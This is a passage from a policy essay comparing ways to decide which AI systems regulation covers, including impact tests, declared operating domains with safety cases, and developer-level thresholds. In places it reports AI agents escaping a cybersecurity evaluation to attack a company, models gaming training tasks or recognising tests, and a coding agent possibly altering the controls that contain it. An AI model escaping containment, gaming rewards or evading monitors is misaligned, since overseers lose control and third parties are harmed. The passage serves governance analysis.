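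The levels also apply only to systems that pass a separate coverage test. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits coverage to about 97 federal institutions and to systems that make or support administrative decisions, those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The system must also assist or replace human judgement. This covers software that sorts benefit applications by criteria it has worked out itself, but not software that sorts them by age and province under a clear legal rule. Unlike the US memorandum, the Canadian directive covers pilots if they affect decisions about real clients. Both governments have so far applied these impact tests to their own offices, which they can direct, and not to private firms.

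### When the assessor gains from a low score

The department that fills in the questionnaire is normally the one that wants the system, and a lower score means less work. *AI Governance on the Ground*, an article by the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, notes that the Canadian assessment and similar tools in Dubai and Ghana all rely on self-assessment. The problem is made worse by an instruction that a department must choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department earns no credit for safeguards it can't confirm, but on risk questions a department that never examined how its system treats disabled applicants could get a lower score than one that looked and found a problem.

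Outside review is the obvious safeguard against a department scoring its own system too low. In Canada, peer reviewers must check the department's questionnaire answers against the available documents to confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy, they should not continue until the department has dealt with it. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. However, the department also selects the reviewers and may pay them, which the Government of Canada lists as a possible conflict of interest. More seriously, Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that scores its system too low may also avoid the check that would have caught the mistake. A system that helps officers handle claims had a raw score of 30 in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which put it in Level I under an earlier questionnaire.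 That score may well be right, but no outside expert had to confirm it. Reviewing a random sample of Level I systems would be a fairly cheap way to check for scores that are too low.

The US memorandum instead adds to its impact test a list of 15 categories of use that officials must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis and risk assessment, decisions about benefits, and screening of job applicants. An official who believes that a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time, and the agency must publish a summary. The general definition still covers uses that nobody thought to list. High-impact uses also need a review by someone who took no part in developing the system, though the reviewer works for the same agency.

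The presumption works only if it is enforced, and the chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting the agency's AI goals. Kupor's memorandum opens by warning that agencies may be harming efficiency and quality by not using AI in hiring. It then explains how résumé screening, which is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, can be excluded from that category. The conditions for exclusion are sensible, but agencies are clearly under pressure to use AI, and they may not apply the presumption consistently.

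### What counts as foreseeable

An impact test can cover only foreseeable harm. Courts have long applied this idea in negligence law, which decides when a careless person must compensate someone they have injured. They generally consider what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so unusual thoughtlessness is no defence. They judge professionals by the knowledge of their profession. EU product liability law is stricter with manufacturers. A manufacturer's own ignorance of a defect is no excuse unless it can show that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. By that standard, a vendor of AI software should know how language models fail, even where a hospital's booking office could not.

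What counts as foreseeable also depends on the date. In 1947, spinal injections left two patients at an English hospital paralysed because the disinfectant in which the glass ampoules of anaesthetic were stored had seeped in through invisible cracks. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that the hospital was not negligent, since nobody knew at the time that this could happen. By 1954, storing ampoules that way would have been careless. A coverage test that considers only what people could foresee on the day of purchase will therefore miss dangers that become common knowledge a year later. Canada partly avoids this by requiring departments to update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change.

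A harm can be foreseeable even when its details are not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody would have predicted, and was badly burned. The House of Lords found for the boy because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury from the lamps, even if the explosion was not. The same reasoning supports impact tests. To decide that a standard covers the hospital's assistant, an assessor needs to foresee only that it might rank an urgent patient too low, not which illness it will misjudge, though whoever designs the assistant's tests will want to know that too. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that many "unintended consequences" of software were merely unanticipated and that a systematic analysis would have found them, though this argument does not extend to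 hazards that no analysis would have found.

Foreseeable harm is still not enough for liability. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman outside her house. The club knew that balls occasionally left the ground, but this had happened only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club did not have to guard against so small a risk. Likelihood therefore matters even where the law seems to require only foresight. The judges could also look back on thirty years of cricket and knew what had happened to Miss Stone, whereas an assessor of a new AI system has to decide before any accident, usually with no record.

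### The Anthropic draft bill

A legislature can also use "foreseeable" much more narrowly. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, circulated a draft bill in the US Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes the required threat as "imminent".

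Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could make that request. Outside evaluators who find an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to report it to the department. The News International notes that the thresholds are high and that the bill comes from a company it would regulate. A rival bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government halt dangerous models.

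In this draft, foreseeable harm triggers an emergency power but does little to determine general coverage. The bill's ordinary duties, such as testing models, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, do not depend on a finding that harm is likely. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, on which the bill builds, would apply them to developers that train very large models and either earn more than 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend more than a billion on AI research. A high threshold makes more sense for an order that shuts down a product than for a duty to file a report, but the draft does not provide a test of which deployments are dangerous enough to regulate. If 400 hospitals used the assistant from deployment A and 60 patients a year died or suffered disabling injuries, the harm would be large enough for the emergency power, but it would not come from any of the three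 listed causes.

### Where the two deployments fall

An impact test covers deployment A once the booking staff follow the assistant's order. Late treatment can kill, and it is easy to foresee that a tool nobody has tested for ranking will sometimes rank badly. If a US federal hospital for veterans used the assistant this way, M-25-21 would presume the use to be high-impact as a form of patient risk assessment. The hospital could hardly rebut that presumption, because the staff do not form their own view of each referral. Canada's directive applies to certain federal institutions, and an ordinary hospital is not one of them. A federal department that sorted its clients this way would be covered, because the software uses its own criteria and supports a decision about those clients.

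It is harder to decide when coverage should begin. If it begins at purchase, because any busy office might misuse a general assistant, the test will cover nearly every office that has a chatbot. If it begins when the ranking starts, someone has to notice the new use. M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor systems for changes in the context of use, but only systems that are already high-impact, which a letter-drafting tool normally is not. The Canadian directive likewise doesn't cover drafting documents if it does not affect anyone's rights or interests, so no scheduled review would be due. A US agency might be most likely to discover the ranking through the inventory of AI uses that it must compile at least once a year, but only if the booking office reports it.

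An impact test would also cover deployment B, the developer's in-house coding agent, because a serious error could do great damage even though the agent has no customers. Under the military standard, a loss of more than ten million dollars is catastrophic, and an agent that can change a large company's code could presumably cause one. But no one has a good estimate of how likely that is, and the only people with enough information to attempt one work for the developer, which wants its engineers to keep using the agent. Setting the tier by severity alone removes the need for that estimate, but the developer would still rate the severity unless someone else did.

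Neither the Canadian directive nor the US memorandum binds a private company, so nobody has to carry out such an assessment of deployment B. The Anthropic draft's emergency power could cover it, because the draft includes escape from the developer's control among its three causes of an emergency, and the power applies to a model's use as well as its release. The Department of Commerce would first have to learn that something was wrong. No customer ever sees the agent, so the warning would have to come from the company, a whistleblower or one of the outside evaluators.

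## The case for approving a system within a declared operating domain

Under an impact test, an official can act only after learning that a deployment is dangerous. The third view of coverage puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. The applicant declares the system's purpose and operating conditions and argues that it is safe in those conditions. Approval covers only what was declared, and any other use is forbidden until someone makes the case for it.

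Supporters argue that nobody can judge whether a system is safe without knowing what people will use it for, and where. A light aircraft that is safe in clear air may be dangerous in freezing cloud, because ice builds up on its wings. Aviation authorities therefore approve aircraft with operating limitations, and a pilot may not fly into known icing unless the manufacturer has shown that the aircraft can fly safely in it.

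A declared domain also makes some disputes easier to settle. To rate the danger of the hospital's assistant in deployment A, an assessor had to guess how often family doctors phone about delayed patients. Under a declared domain, she only has to check whether the approval includes ranking patients. Testing is also easier, because the applicant tests one stated use instead of everything a user might think of.

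### What a car does at the edge of its domain

Engineers call the declared conditions the operational design domain. For an automated car, they include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed. The UN's 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping let the system drive only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The maximum speed was 60 kilometres an hour, which a later amendment raised to 130.

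When the car nears the end of its domain, the system prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, it normally waits at least ten seconds before it slows to a stop. In ten seconds a car covers 167 metres at 60 kilometres an hour and 361 metres at 130. A map shows the end of a motorway from much farther away than that, but a bank of fog can start much closer. The manufacturer therefore also has to plan for the time the car spends outside its domain.

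A driverless car has no driver to hand control to, so it has to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. The safest place to stop depends on the road and traffic, since stopping in lane may be tolerable in slow traffic but very dangerous just past a bend.

Operating domains work fairly well for cars because a car can detect most of its limits and do something reasonably safe when it reaches one. An office assistant usually can't tell what the staff do with its answers.

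### Khlaaf's extension to AI in general

In a 2023 paper, available as a preprint since June 2026, Khlaaf proposed operating domains for all AI systems. She argues that most audits of algorithms measure a system's general properties without considering where people will use it. She calls evaluating the risk of general-purpose models "intractable" because they have too many applications. She divides the operating domain into five categories, shown here with the hospital's assistant as an example.

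| Category | What the assessor considers | The hospital's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Ordering a waiting list |
| Users and agents | Everyone who runs, supervises or is subject to the system | Booking staff, a nurse, patients |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise or spread | Referral letters pasted into a chat window |
| Protected characteristics | Traits that expose some groups to more harm | Age, disability, language |
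| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Patient records, money |

The assessor looks for hazards in combinations of these categories. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training images for a skin-cancer classifier do not properly represent some groups, so the software may miss cancer on darker skin. Her sample lists contain 8 kinds of people, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. A single application therefore has 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations, even before finer subdivisions, though an assessor can dismiss most of them at a glance.

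Khlaaf also wants the assessor to specify what a human supervisor is there to do. The person might correct errors, justify decisions to those affected, slow the process down or take responsibility when something goes wrong. If the hospital says only that a nurse "oversees" the ranking, nobody can tell whether she has the time and authority to change it.

These categories are probably better for finding hazards than for setting a boundary, and an approval would need narrower terms. A speedometer can check a limit of 60 kilometres an hour, but "human health" covers both drafting letters and ranking patients. Protected characteristics and assets mainly describe who or what might be harmed, rather than the conditions in which the system works.

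Khlaaf requires a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, because the same risk can have different causes and consequences in different applications. She compares this with type certification in aviation, where an authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No authority has a standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every setting.

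### A safety case for ranking patients

An applicant who has declared a domain still has to show that the system is safe inside it, usually with a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as a report that uses evidence and organised reasoning to show that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases.

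Suppose the hospital wants to keep ranking patients with the assistant and has to apply for approval. Its safety case might contain the following, in much more detail. (The figures are invented.)

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Adult referrals in English to one department, with the current version of the assistant and a nurse who checks the list every working morning |
| Claim | Of the urgent referrals that the assistant finds hardest to recognise, at most 1 in 100 will wait longer than two weeks |
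| Argument | The assistant ranks at most 1 in 20 of these too low, and the nurse finds at least 4 in 5 of those in time |
| Evidence | The assistant ranked none of 60 past referrals of this kind too low, and in a trial the nurse found all 14 misplaced referrals |
| Void if | The vendor changes the model, the department accepts new kinds of patient, the nurse misses a morning, or she finds more than three misplaced referrals in a year |

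The claim follows from the argument because 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/100. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, it may still make some later, but we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. For 60 referrals, that limit is 1 in 20. The nurse's 14 successes are enough for her part of the argument, because a nurse who overlooked one in five would find all 14 only about 4 per cent of the time. We can be at least 90 per cent confident that both limits hold.

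If the assistant ranked one in ten of these referrals too low, as the earlier risk estimate assumed, it would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of passing the 60-referral test, so the hospital would almost certainly discover the problem. Without the nurse, the hospital would need 300 referrals with no mistakes to support the same claim, which would take five years at 60 a year.

The multiplication is the step most open to doubt. It is valid only if the nurse finds four in five of the referrals that the assistant actually gets wrong. If the trial's organisers planted obviously urgent letters at the bottom of the list, her task was easier than finding the assistant's real mistakes. The letters that mislead the assistant may be vaguely worded, and a tired nurse could misread them too. If she found only half of them, the rate would be 1/20 × 1/2, or 1 in 40, and the claim would be false. A reader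 can spot this weakness in a written argument, but not in an assurance that "a nurse checks the list".

### UL 4600 and the UN driving rules

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the maker of a driverless vehicle to write a safety case. It lists many topics the case must address, including how the vehicle recognises that it is leaving its operating domain, but prescribes no road test or pass mark. An independent assessor examines the case. The manufacturer must also choose indicators that would show if a claim in the case proves false once the vehicle is in service.

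Governments have since taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is for countries where an authority approves vehicle types before sale. The GlobalAutoRegs database (2026) lists it as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The other is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, can write into national law. Its draft took roughly ten years to finalise, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

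Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's management system and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and that their simulations must meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also test on tracks and real roads, and report on safety after the vehicles enter service.

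Track tests alone would be weak evidence. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take 30 years to drive that far. Simulation can cover rare situations much faster, but its results are reliable only if the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

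The rules still need a target level of safety. The January draft required a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard is easy to understand but hard to measure, and two authorities could disagree about whether a careful driver would have braked earlier. There is also little experience with the new rules so far. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) quotes an official of the international motoring federation who calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

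### OpenAI's safety cases for training

AI developers have begun to apply the idea to training, before a system has users. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

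The operating domain of such a run is the sandbox, a closed computing environment in which the model practises. A safety case would have to show that the run will not cause serious harm outside the sandbox. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), discusses four kinds of argument developers can make for a claim like this: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is simple but becomes harder to make as models improve.

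OpenAI's guidelines rely mainly on controls and trustworthiness. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several measures:

- Developers should check training tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them, so that training does not reward cheating.
- They should measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
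- They should attack the sandbox with versions of the model taken from the same run, and close any gaps they find.
- Monitors should detect harmful actions as they happen and be able to pause the run automatically.
- Records of the agents' activity should be tamper-proof.

The third measure deals with a problem that car makers don't have. A model becomes more capable during training, so a sandbox that contained it last week may not contain it next week. The model may also try to escape. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case for a capable agent must therefore account for the possibility that the system might attack the boundary.

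OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review each case and that any of them be able to veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's proposals a good list but doubts that carrying out all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. His doubt seems reasonable, because a list of safeguards becomes an argument only when someone explains why they are enough for the model in question.

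The September guidelines covered only training. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next of three stages: research in sandboxes, use by its own employees, and release. Each stage is in effect a wider operating domain than the one before. During research, OpenAI relies more on containment because it is less certain how the model will behave. Once the model has broader access, its behaviour and the controls on the system matter more.

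### Can a general-purpose model have a domain?

The most serious objection to operating domains for AI is that a general-purpose model doesn't have one. A user can switch the hospital's assistant from drafting a letter to ranking patients to helping with a tax return on the same day, with one sentence each time. The vendor can declare any domain, but people will use the assistant outside it.

Khlaaf replies that this is a reason to approve uses instead of models. Nobody has to evaluate a model for every task before approving it for one. This is convincing as a point about evidence. The hospital's 60 test referrals are evidence of how well the assistant ranks patients, but they are almost no evidence of how well it handles tax returns.

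The reply is weaker on workload. A hospital might use one assistant in 50 different ways. If each assessment took three weeks, a single safety officer would need 150 weeks, or almost three years, even though most of the uses would be harmless. The authority would therefore have to exempt minor uses and define the exemption with a list or an impact test. Road law largely avoids this problem because every motor vehicle needs approval.

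A boundary defined in words is also hard to enforce. The vendor could add a filter that refuses requests to rank patients. If it caught 95 per cent of them and staff made 20 a day, they would still get about one answer a day, and they would soon learn which wording works. The filter would at least remind staff that ranking is not allowed, which may be enough for those who fell into the habit without thinking.

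Aviation practice also supports a compromise that Khlaaf's comparison leaves out. An aircraft engine gets its own type certificate, but the authority still has to approve the aircraft with the engine installed. An AI model could likewise get its own approval for properties that matter in every use, such as how reliably it follows instructions. The hospital could then cite the vendor's evidence for those properties and would need to supply only the evidence about ranking patients.

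### The Nimrod safety case

People who write safety cases usually want the system approved. Critics therefore fear that a safety case will only defend a conclusion everyone has already reached, and a British military accident shows that this can happen.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a large Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, attributed the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. His *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) calls it "an accident waiting to happen". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before the fire. The safety case took almost four years and cost more than 400,000 pounds, according to a passage from the inquiry's report in *Normalisation of deviance* (London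 Review of Books).

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that they treated the work as an "archaeological" exercise, collecting old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe without looking for gaps.

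The 30 years of safe flying were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the conditions had changed. In his speech, published in Judiciary UK's *“PIPER 25” OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE*, Haddon-Cave mentions fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, growing maintenance problems as the aircraft aged, and heavier use from the late 1990s in places such as Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. A good safety record in one operating domain is weak evidence of safety in another. The Nimrod's safety case should have examined whether the earlier record still applied to an old aircraft flying these missions.

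Haddon-Cave found that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, according to the extract in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Nobody can test that claim, but it is plausible, since a competent engineer could have seen that fuel might leak near a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what might go wrong. The new name would probably change little unless someone with the power to reject the case also read it critically.

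OpenAI has tried to ensure that its safety cases have critical readers. Its guidelines include written dissents, in which staff imagine before a run how it could fail. The head of safety is one of the senior managers with a veto, but they all work for the company that wants the run to continue. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some internal models, data and staff, to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will check four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

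This is more outside scrutiny than most safety cases in AI have had, but the access has limits. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The history of the Nimrod safety case supports her, since the aircraft's engineers knew a good deal about its fuel leaks. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

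### Approving the two deployments

If Deployment A is approved only for drafting letters, it breaks the rules as soon as booking staff ask the assistant to rank a referral letter. No one has to estimate how many patients might suffer. The hospital must stop using the assistant for ranking, or apply for approval with a safety case like the one above. If the vendor had asked for approval for "general office work", the authority should have refused, because no realistic set of tests could support so broad a claim.

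Someone still has to discover the ranking, but the approval can make this easier by requiring the hospital to review a random sample of 50 of the assistant's conversations every month. If one in ten conversations involved ranking patients, the chance of the sample containing none of them would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. The hospital would have to choose the reviewers carefully, because they would see confidential medical details.

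For deployment B, the coding agent that a developer uses only internally, the declared domain might be certain parts of the company's network, with human approval required for any change to security settings. The safety case would have to show that the agent cannot alter the controls that keep it there. This is harder to show for the agent than for a car, which cannot move the barrier at the edge of its road. The agent's job is to change the company's code, and some of that code may enforce the limits.

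Whether deployment B needs approval depends on whether the law treats internal use as deployment. If the developer were OpenAI, its November policy would require a safety review before employees could use the agent, but OpenAI can change that policy at any time. The company's leaders have since proposed common standards requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open the method of enforcement and the role of governments.

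## The case for covering the developer and the model before release

The first three views of coverage all start from how a system is used. None of them fits Deployment B well, the coding agent that a developer keeps for its own engineers, because the engineers may give it a different job every hour and no outsider sees the results. On the fourth view, the law should place duties on the developer and the model from training onward, even if no one has decided what the model is for.

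A general-purpose model has too many uses for an authority to assess them all, but they all depend on the same model. If training has left the model prone to ignore instructions, every product built on it has the same fault, and the developer can correct it once for everybody. The developer also knows much more than its customers about how it trained the model.

Harm can also come before release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) mentions internal misuse, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems. An employee could use an unreleased model to write attack software. A thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) could run it without the developer's safeguards. An agent could do damage on its own while engineers were still testing it. A safety test just before release would come too late in all these cases.

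### Regulating the firm

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the large firms that build the most capable ("frontier") models, rather than individual models or uses. Financial regulation offers a precedent, since supervisors examine a bank's capital and controls as a whole and do not approve each loan.

One argument for covering the developer is that some of the risk depends on how it operates, including how well it guards its weights, what it lets unreleased models do and whether employees can safely report a problem. If two developers trained identical models, the one with careless security would pose the greater risk. Models are also hard to regulate because developers retrain them, combine them and let them work longer on each problem, so officials may struggle to tell where one model ends and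 the next begins. A firm is easier to regulate because it has accounts, a legal identity and directors who can answer for it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest triggers such as a firm's yearly spending on AI research and development. Such a trigger exempts start-ups and university groups, which could not afford a compliance department. It also exempts any of them that build something dangerous.

An entity-based law can't ignore models. If it requires a test before release, somebody has to decide whether an updated model is new enough to need another test. But the firm would need a safety organisation before that question came up, and that organisation would be responsible for everything the firm did with its models, including those it never sold.

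### Compute, revenue and spending

Legislators have so far relied mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that the model adjusts during training and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

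The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable.

The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a collection of legal definitions of AI on Aspen Digital's website, explain that the model should also generate language, or turn text into images or video. Neither criterion is conclusive. A model that only transcribes speech is probably too narrow to qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

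California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, bases developers' obligations on both training compute and revenue. As enacted in 2025, it covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU figure. A covered developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than 500 million dollars in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but still treats which companies to cover as one of the decisions California faces in implementing it.

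Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of what a firm does before it sells anything. A laboratory that raises three billion dollars, spends it all on training and has no customers could own the most capable model in the country and still be exempt from publishing a framework. The billion-dollar spending test in Anthropic's policy framework would cover such a laboratory.

### Measuring what a model can do

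Compute and money are only proxies for danger, while a capability threshold depends on what the model can do in tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

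OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards against the associated risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier judged only that Astra might be this capable, and the company needed more tests to decide.

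A developer can calculate compute and spending before it starts training, but it can measure a capability only once the model exists. This is the main drawback of capability thresholds for anyone who wants coverage to begin early. Developers can forecast the next model's capabilities, but a legal duty based on a forecast is easy to dispute.

OpenAI has since proposed that the industry set common benchmarks using perplexity, alongside other evaluations (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Every developer would then at least be measured the same way. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

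Perplexity takes little compute to calculate. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

Other politicians would ban AI above a certain level of capability. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to something unacceptable. A court would presumably want a more exact definition before imprisoning an executive.

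### The thresholds of three companies

When companies write their own thresholds, the same model may trigger safeguards at one company but not at another. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found that OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, so a shared minimum looks feasible. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy left open whether to set one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category, though the company still tests for these abilities.

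Even the two similar levels are defined differently. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model is likely to cause compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's level but not Google DeepMind's, for example if few attackers could access it.

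Anterola and colleagues propose to translate both into expected yearly harm, which they calculate for each kind of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They subtract the harm criminals would do without AI from the harm criminals would do with the model's help, then multiply the difference by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. In an invented example, criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim 400,000 dollars, so the yearly harm is 80 million dollars. With the model's help, they make 15,000 attempts and 3 per cent succeed, which raises the harm to 180 million. The model adds 100 million dollars of harm a year if anyone can use it online.

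If the developer admits only vetted customers and this cuts exposure to a tenth, the added harm falls to 10 million dollars. If it publishes the weights and exposure triples, the added harm rises to 300 million. Under a limit of 50 million, the developer could supply the model to vetted customers but not to the public.

The real inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90 per cent range from 100 billion to a trillion. They present their success rates and release factors as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. They were able to set a threshold for AI that automates AI research, based on whether the pace of AI progress breaks its earlier trend, and they think this threshold already covers what all three companies' policies describe.

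Vague policies also make companies harder to compare. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that adopted all its competitors' best practices would have scored 54. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like pausing development. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards without any one company appearing to fall behind. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

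### Hazard levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, would have the government, rather than companies, set the thresholds. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models and review their safeguards during development.

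The proposal draws on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. The nuclear comparison helps only partly. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much of each radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can measure, but nobody has a comparable measure for a model's ability to help design a pathogen. Agencies could instead describe the levels in words, as they do for biosafety, but examiners would then need a great deal of expertise to apply them consistently.

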